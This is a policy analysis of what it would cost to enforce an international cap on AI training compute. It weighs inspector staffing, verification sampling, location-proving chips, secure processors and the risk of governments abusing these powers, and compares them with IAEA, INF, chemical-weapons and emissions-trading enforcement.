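Declared facilities would accept continuous on-site verification. Inspectors would do most of it at first, supported by cameras, sensors and repeat runs of declared work.

The cost of constant on-site inspection depends heavily on the number of sites. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five employees, so a site with one American and one Chinese inspector always present would need ten. Covering all 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts would take 3,350 to 13,250 inspectors, costing $670 million to $2.65 billion a year at an assumed $200,000 each. Covering the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would take 100,000 to 300,000 inspectors and cost $20 billion to $60 billion a year. These rough figures are too high because many of the buildings contain no AI chips, but they explain why the draft lets the agency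 order countries to move their chips to fewer sites. If cameras and sensors could replace the inspectors at night and at weekends, the wage bill would fall by more than half.

When inspectors can't establish what a facility is doing, its owner has to switch the chips off. This limits public spending but can cost the owner much more. A site's 10,000 H100s cost about $312 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16, or $78 million a year if they last four years. The site's ten inspectors would cost the public $2 million a year, and the owner would lose as much in idle chips from a shutdown of nine or ten days. An inspectorate's budget could therefore stay constant for years while the combined cost to the public and owners rose.

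The approval rules would also burden developers. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give the agency supervised access to all the training data, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Sixteen H100s take a week for a run of that size, but 10,000 take about 17 minutes, so one large site could in principle do 85 such runs a day. Inspectors couldn't examine the data for that many. The draft allows the agency to presume approval for safe categories of work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Developers doing other work would probably have to wait, and would do less research as a result.

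Changes to existing models need a separate limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues would ban further training of such models above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach this lower limit in about ten weeks, compared with two years for the main cap, so the limit on unmonitored chips is much less effective against prohibited further training.

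*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check a facility without watching everything it does. The operator records what its chips do, and inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their stated speed for 8-bit work. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator would have to account for 98.7% of them. With 100,000 H100s, it would have to account for 99.87%.

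Inspectors could do some of this work through random checks. Suppose they rerun small, equal samples of the declared work and always notice a false declaration. If a forbidden run took up 1.3% of the smaller site's time, about 230 samples would give them a 95% chance of catching it. The larger site would need about 2,300, because the same run would take up about a tenth as much of its time. Gathering chips into larger buildings therefore reduces the number of buildings to staff but not the number of samples. Rerunning the samples would take little computing, though real jobs don't divide so neatly. Scher and Thiergart think it would be harder to find a data centre in which to rerun them, because both sides would need to trust it with their secrets.

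The United States and China would initially pay for the agency and would have to agree on its budget. Either could weaken inspections without leaving the agreement by refusing to approve the budget. The agency's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. If better algorithms required a lower limit every year, the two governments would have to agree every year to stricter rules and probably to pay for more inspections.

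### Controls on research, and penalties

The draft also restricts research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but think the agreement would fail without them. They worry about sudden jumps in training efficiency as well as the steady fall in the compute needed for training. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient. A similar advance would cut the safe number of unmonitored chips from 16 to about two, leaving no time to hire inspectors or negotiate. A new kind of AI might not need large amounts of compute, and monitoring the chips would then achieve little.

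Authorities would check researchers through interviews, intelligence gathering and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unapproved methods, which would be a sign of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Interviewing 10,000 researchers twice a year, at one working day per interview, would take about 90 interviewers. This is far fewer people than the facilities could need, so the main drawbacks of checking researchers would be lost discoveries and less freedom for the researchers.

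Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to disrupt the offending project. They would also deny AI chips and the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. Countries that impose sanctions lose some trade, and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

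A site with 10,000 H100s can complete a forbidden run in 28 hours, long before diplomats could agree on sanctions. The threat of punishment might deter a government from starting the run, but stopping it in time would require cutting the power. The agreement would therefore need rapid detection and a way to disable the chips, even if its penalties were severe.

### What a higher cap would change

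Governments could make enforcement easier by setting a higher cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips as the limit outside monitored facilities partly because 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If two years is a sufficient margin, each tenfold increase in the cap allows ten times as many chips outside those facilities.

| Cap on a training run | H100s that would need two years to reach it | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it |
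|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 160 | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,600 | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16,000 | 3 years |

With a cap of 10²⁷, inspectors could concentrate on secret sites with more than 16,000 H100s, which satellites have a reasonable chance of finding unless the owner tries to conceal them. If the cap were 10²⁵, inspectors might have to look for sites little larger than a shipping container. Two of the rival proposals described earlier are nearer the bottom of the table. *A Narrow Path* would license sites with up to about 5,000 H100s, which could reach 10²⁶ in eight months. *Keep the Future Human* would allow about 50,000, which could reach 10²⁷ in the same time.

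Even with a higher cap, inspectors couldn't always ignore smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect anyone breaking an agreement to spread the work across several sites, perhaps of about 5,000 chips each, and conclude that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring. Ten hidden sites of 1,600 H100s each could together reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years if combining them caused no loss of speed. Long-distance connections would slow them down, but better methods for distributed training would reduce the slowdown.

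The choice of cap also depends on how much training compute it takes to make a model dangerous. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP are safe today, governments could start with a cap at that level and avoid the hardest searches for several years. Scher and colleagues start lower as a precaution. If a government set the cap too high and somebody trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as further training. A higher cap is therefore easier to enforce at first but could lead to much more intrusive enforcement later.

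### What monitoring devices could save

Supporters of compute limits often argue that technology will reduce the cost of enforcement. Scher and Thiergart find that inspectors with enough access to a facility can often make up for missing monitoring devices, so an agreement wouldn't have to wait for them. The expensive, labour-intensive methods would come first, and devices could gradually replace some of the people.

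One device would show roughly where a chip is. Servers in known places would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the chip would need strong protection against tampering. Location checks could replace many visits to count chips and wouldn't reveal the exact site, but they also wouldn't show what a chip was computing.

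A simpler measure limits the connections between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends and receives very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and manufacturers would need only minor changes to existing technology. A group of 128 H100s would take 25 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so this size would suit a cap at that level. But the same group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so a cap of 10²⁴ would need groups closer to 16 chips. Smaller groups have less memory, so some permitted models might not fit or might run slowly.

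The most ambitious device is a secure processor beside each AI chip, called a Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip could connect to. An enclosure might destroy the processor's contents, or the chip itself, if somebody tampered with it. FlexHEGs could replace much of the work of inspectors, but people would have to make, fit and repair them. If fitting took 20 minutes per chip, equipping 16 million chips would keep about 3,000 people busy for a year, though they would do most of this work only once.

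AI systems might also do some of the inspecting. An AI that both governments trusted could examine a developer's code and data, then report only whether it had found a violation. This would protect the developer's secrets and reduce the number of experts the agency needs to read applications. But the governments would have to agree that nobody had secretly influenced the AI, and Scher and Thiergart say the approach depends on favourable advances in the technology. They also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates an agreement, which they think is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require human inspectors to approve training in person, so under its present terms AI could reduce the inspectors' reading but not replace them.

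| Method | Cost it would reduce | Cost it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that prove their location | Visits to count chips | Stronger chip security and protection of the keys |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Inspection of code and data | Less speed for permitted work that needs many chips |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Inspectors on site | Design, fitting, repairs and protection against misuse |
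| AI systems as inspectors | Experts' time and loss of secrets | Building and testing a system that both sides trust |

None of these methods does much to find a hidden chip. A smuggler won't fit a location device voluntarily, and Scher and colleagues point out that owners of unlocated chips could refuse to update their software. The savings would come from declared chips, and from new ones if every factory installed the devices. For those chips, lowering the size limit would matter less, because a working device can report on a lone chip as easily as on one in a group of 10,000.

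The savings may also come late. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on devices of this general kind. They adopted another group's estimate of two to five years for devices that could resist a capable state trying to cheat undetected. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years, for a total of three to seven. But if training efficiency triples every year, the 16-chip limit has to fall to one chip after 2.5 years. Inspectors would then face the most difficult years without the devices, unless governments had also slowed research. Less secure versions could be ready within months and might be adequate for a company with a good record, but not for a hostile state.

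### The danger that governments would abuse these powers

A government that can track chips, inspect training and question researchers could use those powers for other ends. It might harass a scientist who criticised it, or copy a foreign company's secrets during an inspection. Remote switches would also let officials or hackers shut down a hospital's or a newspaper's AI services. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Investigators would not have to prove intent, but a developer who made an innocent mistake would face a very serious accusation.

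Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse parts of the agreement, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. They say that if nobody intervenes, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people could then control the most powerful technology ever made. They also note that the US government already conducts surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts some nuclear research. They argue that shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness would reduce the risk of abuse.

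This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its owners could control it, but much weaker for someone who expects slow progress, because the agreement would then create new powers without preventing much harm. Shared control also protects governments better than individuals. An American veto could stop China from turning the agency against American companies, but a veto by either country would do little for a researcher being questioned by their own country's officials.

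Inspection powers might last for decades, so even a small yearly risk of serious abuse could add up. A 1% chance each year would become 26% over 30 years, even if the inspectorate never grew. Courts and independent auditors could reduce this risk, but they would also need money and access to secret records. Governments could limit it more cheaply by choosing methods that reveal little. For example, a restricted cable between groups of chips gives an official less to abuse than a complete copy of a developer's training data.

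### Where international talks stand

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials held the first round of a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網. The two governments then announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Both governments described its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, as quoted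 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Even the incident channel needs some means of enforcement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. These arrangements cost far less than stationing inspectors in data centres, and either government would benefit from hearing about an accident that threatened it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

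Bessent set slightly broader aims for the dialogue before Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November. He expected it to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could make later inspections easier by giving both countries a common way to judge a model, but they wouldn't require either country to open a facility or give up any compute.

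After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance could be harder to verify than with a compute cap, because an inspector can count chips but can't easily establish whether a commander made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

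Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He didn't say what they would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the rules would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Earlier that week, he had told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported. A loose understanding between the two governments would be compatible with that position, but a cap with an international inspectorate would be hard to reconcile with it.

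The United States and China are also building separate groups of partners. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes the American-led Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on AI supply chains with 26 signatories, and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. A worldwide cap would need countries from both groups, and rival memberships could make them less willing to accept the same inspectors. But some countries have joined both, and Australia and Singapore were still talking to China about AI days after signing a Pax Silica declaration.

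Scher and colleagues recognise that governments aren't ready for their full agreement and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods would fit that first stage, though neither commits the two countries to a second stage. In November, both governments confirmed that the next round of the dialogue would be on the 27th, according to 聯合新聞網.

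## The record of nuclear, chemical and missile inspections

The talks between the United States and China have so far put no inspectors in place, so evidence about the cost of inspection over several decades has to come from inspections of older weapons. The longest record is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. The IAEA calls its system of accounting and inspection "safeguards". Since the 1980s, its members have given it more and more to check but have refused to let its budget grow much faster than inflation.

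### From one reactor to 1,400 sites

The IAEA's safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries in 1959, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1987). It had no inspectors, agreements to enforce or facilities to check. The first inspection was in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. Early agreements covered only what one country had bought from another, typically a single reactor, according to *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* in Issues in Science and Technology.

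The task of nuclear inspection became much larger after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept checks on all their nuclear material, including material they had produced themselves. By the late 1970s, safeguards had become the largest programme in the IAEA's budget, according to Mayhew and Kirsten's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*.

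Growth has slowed since then, but it hasn't stopped. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006* (2007) covers 162 states. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. The Egyptian outlet elbalad.news reported that the number of sites passed 1,400 in 2025, while field activities fell to just under 3,000. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the IAEA also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

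| Year | What safeguards covered | Money for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Nothing | No separate budget |
| 1997 | Nearly all non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities | $93 million, including $11 million in voluntary contributions |
| 2023 | 189 states and over 1,300 sites, with more than 14,000 inspector-days in the field | €163.8 million, plus €28.4 million in voluntary contributions |
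| 2024 | 190 states and over 1,300 sites, with more than 3,000 field activities | €167.7 million, plus voluntary contributions |
| 2025 | 190 states and over 1,400 sites, with nearly 3,000 field activities | €167.7 million, plus voluntary contributions |

The figure for inspector-days comes from Nuclear Engineering International. US prices nearly doubled between 1997 and 2023, so after currency conversion, total spending rose by perhaps a fifth in real terms. Over sixty years, spending on nuclear inspection therefore rose steeply once, when most of the world joined the system, and then grew slowly for decades.

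### A budget that donors held down

The slow growth was a political choice. In 1985, the Geneva Group of the largest contributors to UN agencies urged the IAEA to let its budget rise only with inflation. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited US government programmes for Congress, found that members had generally kept to this policy since. It also reports that poorer members, who value the IAEA's help with nuclear technology more than its inspections, insisted on a balance between the two. Findlay's *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (2025) explains that any increase for safeguards still has to come with a roughly proportionate one for technical help, so an extra inspector costs members more than the inspector's salary.

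When inflation was high, a budget meant to have zero real growth shrank in real terms. Between 2019 and 2023, the safeguards budget grew by 12.5% while euro area prices rose by 17.6%, cutting its purchasing power by about 4%. According to Mayhew and Kirsten, the IAEA needed 11.6% more in 2023 to keep pace with inflation but received 6.6% more. Members' late payments reduced the available money further, and at the end of 2021 they owed €81 million, about a fifth of that year's regular budget.

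Findlay reports that the shortage increasingly forces the IAEA to freeze safeguards posts, because it may not use voluntary contributions to pay for inspections. It does use them for much of the work that makes inspections useful. Its regular budget for 2025 left voluntary donors to fund €10.3 million of instruments and related services, €3.2 million of training and €5.7 million of computer upgrades. Donors can withdraw this money at any time, and GAO found that the United States alone provided almost 40% of all safeguards funds in 1997.

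IAEA members approved a budget increase in 2003, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls later rises minimal and quotes a 2007 warning from Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, that underfunding would lead to "the failure of critical IAEA functions." *Evolution of Safeguards over Time* (Kollar and Mathews, 2009) projected large resource gaps if the funding policy continued. Yet in 2025 the IAEA reached conclusions about 179 of its 190 states. Either it became more efficient or its checks became less thorough, and outsiders can't tell which from a list of conclusions.

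The IAEA's budget is poor evidence that rigorous inspections stay cheap, because donors fixed the spending first and inspectors did what they could with it. Estimating what it would have cost to keep the level of protection constant would require knowing how many violations a better-funded agency would have caught.

### How Iraq widened the task

The inspection system's worst failure was in Iraq, even though inspectors did the job that member states had given them. They regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and checked the material there while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme. The programme came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council sent in inspectors with much wider powers.

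Diplomats had already seen the need for stronger rules. Mayhew (2023) notes that they drafted recommendations for an NPT conference in 1990 but never formally adopted them. After Iraq, governments accepted measures they had previously resisted. From 1995, the IAEA used existing powers to make more unannounced inspections and to test dust, soil and water for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium. In 1997, it adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each state could choose to sign. The protocol gives inspectors information about research, equipment manufacture and nuclear trade, and lets them visit sites with no declared nuclear material.

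Looking for secret nuclear programmes required a different kind of analysis as well as more places to visit. To check declared material, inspectors compare measurements with a country's accounts, a procedure the IAEA describes as well understood and largely quantitative. But analysts have to assess everything known about a country's nuclear activities before they can conclude that it has no secret programme. One official told GAO that finding no trace of enrichment doesn't prove that none took place.

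The IAEA told its members that the stronger system would cost $34 million over six years from 1997, and that it expected to offset the yearly expense by 2002 by cutting certain routine reactor inspections by two-thirds. GAO was sceptical, partly because members disagreed about when to make the cuts. Canada's representative wanted planning to begin at once. American officials thought it unwise to replace inspections that worked with untested methods, and preferred to run both for some years. The budget increase of 2003 came a year after the new system was supposed to have become cost-neutral. Smaller savings than expected may have been one reason for the increase, though the IAEA also had other demands on its money.

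Governments were also slow to accept the new duties. Seven states had signed an Additional Protocol by March 1998, and the number with one in force did not reach 138 until 2025. In 1974, the IAEA introduced simplified arrangements for countries with little or no nuclear material. Its board decided in 2005 that these were a weakness, but each country concerned had to agree to a change, and 11 were still using the old text at the end of 2025. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about those 11.

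### Whether trust and cameras saved inspectors' time

States that accept the Additional Protocol can eventually qualify for fewer routine inspections. Inspectors first examine the whole country for several years. If they find no sign of diversion or secret activities, the IAEA can declare that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, and then visit less often. At some power reactors, for example, it can check spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

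This resembles Harrington's model of targeted inspection, except that a state earns fewer visits by revealing more about itself as well as by passing inspections. From 1980 to 2022, inspection days rose as more states adopted the Additional Protocol and fell by about 176 a year for each state that moved to the lighter regime. That estimate looks too high, because across the 75 states that now have the IAEA's full clearance it would mean 13,200 fewer days a year, nearly as many as inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The relationship also disappears in a fuller comparison that counts inspections instead of days. Still, the pattern supports the idea that heavy scrutiny at the start can reduce the workload later.

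But many states have not reached the cheaper stage. In 2025, the IAEA was still assessing whether 63 of the 138 states with an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear activities. It had fully cleared the other 75, the same number as in 2024.

Remote monitoring saved less than its supporters had hoped. In 1995, the IAEA estimated that cameras and electronic seals at 79 facilities could replace two-thirds of the inspection effort there and save $2.3 million a year. Installing them would cost $6.25 million and running them nearly $1 million a year, so they would take almost five years to pay for themselves. A breakdown could cancel the saving, because inspectors would have to return to re-establish how much material was present. They might also make short-notice visits to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment.

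A safeguards director told GAO that remote monitoring would reduce travel but might not greatly reduce the number of inspectors, since somebody has to analyse the images. Inspectors' pay made up 58% of direct inspection costs in 1996. The IAEA credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 inspection days in 2010, equal to 2% of the time its inspectors spent in the field in 2023. In the data from 1980 to 2022, additional remote links were associated with slightly more inspection days, possibly because the IAEA installs them where it has the most work.

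Cameras and sensors in data centres could run into the same difficulty. They would replace the inspectors who walk around the building, but people would still have to work out what the readings mean. Automated analysis is much better now than in the 1990s, so the saving could be larger if both sides trust the software.

### Iran: intensive monitoring, then none

Iran is the IAEA's most expensive case. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA agreed to verify its compliance. Inspectors had to watch equipment that safeguards don't normally cover, such as centrifuge parts in storage. The IAEA set up an office of more than 250 staff for the work. It took most of them from other parts of the safeguards department and didn't permanently replace them, which left fewer permanent staff for inspections elsewhere.

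The Iran nuclear agreement collapsed after the United States left it in 2018. Findlay reports that the IAEA was still carrying out some of the verification in 2024 and 2025, and paying for most of that work from its regular budget instead of voluntary contributions.

In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost access. The next month, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect within one month the diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb (IAEA report, 2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA statement, 2025), but a year after the attacks they had still not seen the damaged ones. Azatutyun, citing the Associated Press, reported that the IAEA could no longer state the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. The last estimate was 440.9 kilograms enriched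 to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

Lost access can make inspection look cheaper, because inspectors who can't enter a site spend no days there, but it adds work later. If Iran readmits the IAEA, inspectors will have to trace a stockpile that nobody has independently measured since before the attacks, and some of the evidence may lie under rubble.

A year-long gap in inspections would do even more damage to a compute cap, because trained models are easier to duplicate than uranium. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Inspectors could return and account for every chip, but the state might already have copied the trained models to another country.

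### Inspections that came to an end

Some inspections end. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years. They watched every truck that left the gate to make sure none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

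Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty remained a small burden because there was so little to check. Each side had destroyed its existing missiles of the banned types, so a single new one would have been a violation. The inspections ended because the treaty allowed them for only 13 years. Ending them saved money but did not show that they were no longer needed. The ban had no end date, and the temptation to break it returned. In 2019, years after the last inspections, the United States withdrew from the treaty, having accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

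A similar post outside a chip factory looks affordable. At the $200,000 per inspector assumed earlier, thirty people would cost $6 million a year, and posts at 20 factories would cost $120 million a year. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles as long as a truck. A chip fits in a pocket, so inspectors at a chip factory would have to open boxes and compare serial numbers with production records.

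The size of the Votkinsk team also suggests that the earlier estimate of ten inspectors per data centre may be too low. With thirty at each, the annual cost for the sites above 10 megawatts would rise to between $2 billion and $8 billion.

The burden of inspecting chemical weapons has partly ended. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, countries declared their stockpiles and destroyed them under international inspection. The United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Because the destruction was permanent, inspectors no longer had to guard those weapons or watch them being destroyed. But civilian factories can make the ingredients for new weapons, and some countries may not have declared everything. The organisation that enforces the convention still has around 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

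Inspection work at a nuclear site usually rises when the site closes, then falls. More than 200 nuclear facilities had closed permanently by March 2023. Findlay explains that when a reactor shuts down, inspectors typically install extra cameras and monitors to follow the removal of its fuel. They have much less to do once the fuel has gone, and routine inspection stops when the owner has removed or disabled the essential equipment. The IAEA still monitors the spent fuel wherever it goes, including in underground stores meant to stay closed for centuries. Germany switched off its last reactors in 2023, but its enrichment plant and fuel factory still need inspectors.

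Chips are easier than uranium in this respect, because an old chip loses most of its value within a decade and its owner can crush it in front of an inspector. Nuclear material lasts so long that almost every year's production adds to the total under safeguards. The number of chips under inspection is growing very quickly now, but it could level off if factories made only enough to replace the old ones.

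### What 33 treaties have in common

Iraq, Iran and Votkinsk are single cases, and someone else might pick different ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that lists 99 ways of checking compliance from 33 arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. They analysed it at a two-day event in April 2026 with about 60 participants, and sorted the inspections by who carried them out: the parties, an organisation the treaty created, or an existing one.

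Treaties between two countries used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. In treaties among many countries, independent organisations did the inspecting in 47% of cases, about ten times the 4.9% share in two-country treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is because hundreds of countries can't easily arrange to inspect one another, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. The tenfold ratio is imprecise because there were only 99 mechanisms in total, so the 4.9% represents fewer than five cases.

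The most relevant finding for costs is that organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other. Examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities around the world used to detect nuclear tests. A permanent organisation can spread the cost of such equipment over decades and many countries. The database doesn't show whether the equipment lowered total costs, because it records what treaties allow but not what anyone spent. GAO's doubts about the savings are still better evidence on that.

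Some monitoring costs never appear in an inspectorate's accounts. Ten agreements in the database forbid the parties to interfere with each other's spy satellites and similar equipment, and seven forbid concealment. All 17 clauses come from two-country treaties, in which the superpowers relied on intelligence systems they already owned. The United States and China could monitor large data centres in much the same way. Other members of a compute agreement would have to trust what those two countries told them or pay for their own sources.

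Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that AI would be harder to inspect than older weapons. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors might therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical inspector only has to identify a substance. This objection is strongest against rules that require regulators to approve training runs case by case. A plain cap on FLOP avoids much of the problem, just as the IAEA can count uranium without judging whether a reactor should be built.

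A more general problem is that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If each of the ten inspectors per large data centre cost $500,000 instead of $200,000, the total would be two and a half times as high, at $1.7 billion to $6.6 billion a year. Most inspectors wouldn't need such rare skills, because much of the work would be counting chips and checking seals. But an inspectorate with no experts of its own would have trouble recognising a disguised training run. The chemical weapons inspectorate also loses knowledge because it makes staff leave after seven years.

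The most serious concern is how fast AI changes. The procedures that chemical inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures and retraining their staff. Repeated work normally gets cheaper as people learn, but much of what AI inspectors learned would soon be out of date.

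Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that countries tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. They suggest letting unusual computing activity trigger one automatically. Governments would then avoid having to make an awkward accusation, but every false alarm would lead to an inspection.

### What carries over to chips

The scale of nuclear inspection suggests that enforcing a loose cap on AI compute would be feasible. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 sites, close to the upper estimate for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts, on a regular budget of about €129,000 per site. At that rate, covering all 335 to 1,325 of those data centres would cost €43 million to €171 million a year. Covering the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would cost €1.3 billion to €3.9 billion a year. These estimates use the IAEA's average budget per site,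 and some nuclear sites take far more work than others.

Nuclear inspection costs much less than permanent staffing because inspectors are rarely on site. They spent about 11 days at the average site in 2023. Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and the time it takes to make a bomb from diverted material. It aims to detect diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, which is among its strictest goals, and diversion of natural uranium within a year.

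The cap determines whether compute inspectors could visit as rarely as IAEA inspectors do. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need four months for a forbidden run, so monthly visits would give inspectors several chances to interrupt it. With a cap of 10²⁴, the same cluster would need 28 hours, and almost any run could start and finish between two visits. A strict cap therefore needs people or reliable devices on site all the time, so the IAEA's low cost per site can't be used to estimate the cost of enforcing one.

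At any level, inspectors who check only what a country declares can report good results every year while the real violation takes place somewhere else, as happened in Iraq. Nuclear inspectors can search for undeclared sites partly by taking dust samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment and reprocessing. A small data centre's heat and power use are much less distinctive, so undeclared chip sites will probably be harder to find.

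Governments would also have to revise the rules much faster than they revised nuclear safeguards. They took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to agree on the Additional Protocol, and most of the states that now have one joined later. If training efficiency tripled every year, a compute limit would have to fall 729-fold in six years to give the same protection. An agreement that needed new signatures for every reduction would quickly fall behind, so its members would have to agree at the start who may lower the limit and how the inspectorate will pay for the extra work.

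## Emissions caps, fishing quotas and wartime rationing

Governments have limited pollution, fishing and wartime purchases of scarce goods, and some of these limits took far more effort to enforce than others. Limits that governments impose on their own economies are closer to a domestic compute cap than arms control is, because the same government can inspect, fine and prosecute everyone who has to obey. Some also become stricter every year without new negotiations, such as the European Union's cap on greenhouse gas emissions, which falls by an amount already written into law.

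### Monitors in smokestacks

The US Acid Rain Program has limited sulphur dioxide from power plants since 1995. It is a cap-and-trade system, in which the government issues a fixed number of allowances and lets firms buy and sell them. Each allowance permits one ton of sulphur dioxide. After each year, a plant must surrender enough allowances to cover its emissions.

According to McAllister's *Enforcing Cap-and-Trade*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured those emissions by requiring coal plants to install instruments that continuously sampled the gas in their smokestacks. The plants sent the agency hourly figures every quarter. About 36% of generating units had these instruments, but those units produced 96% of emissions. The agency's computers checked the figures and helped officials decide which plants to visit. When an instrument failed, the plant had to use estimates that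 became less favourable to it as more data went missing, so its owner had a good reason to repair the instrument quickly.

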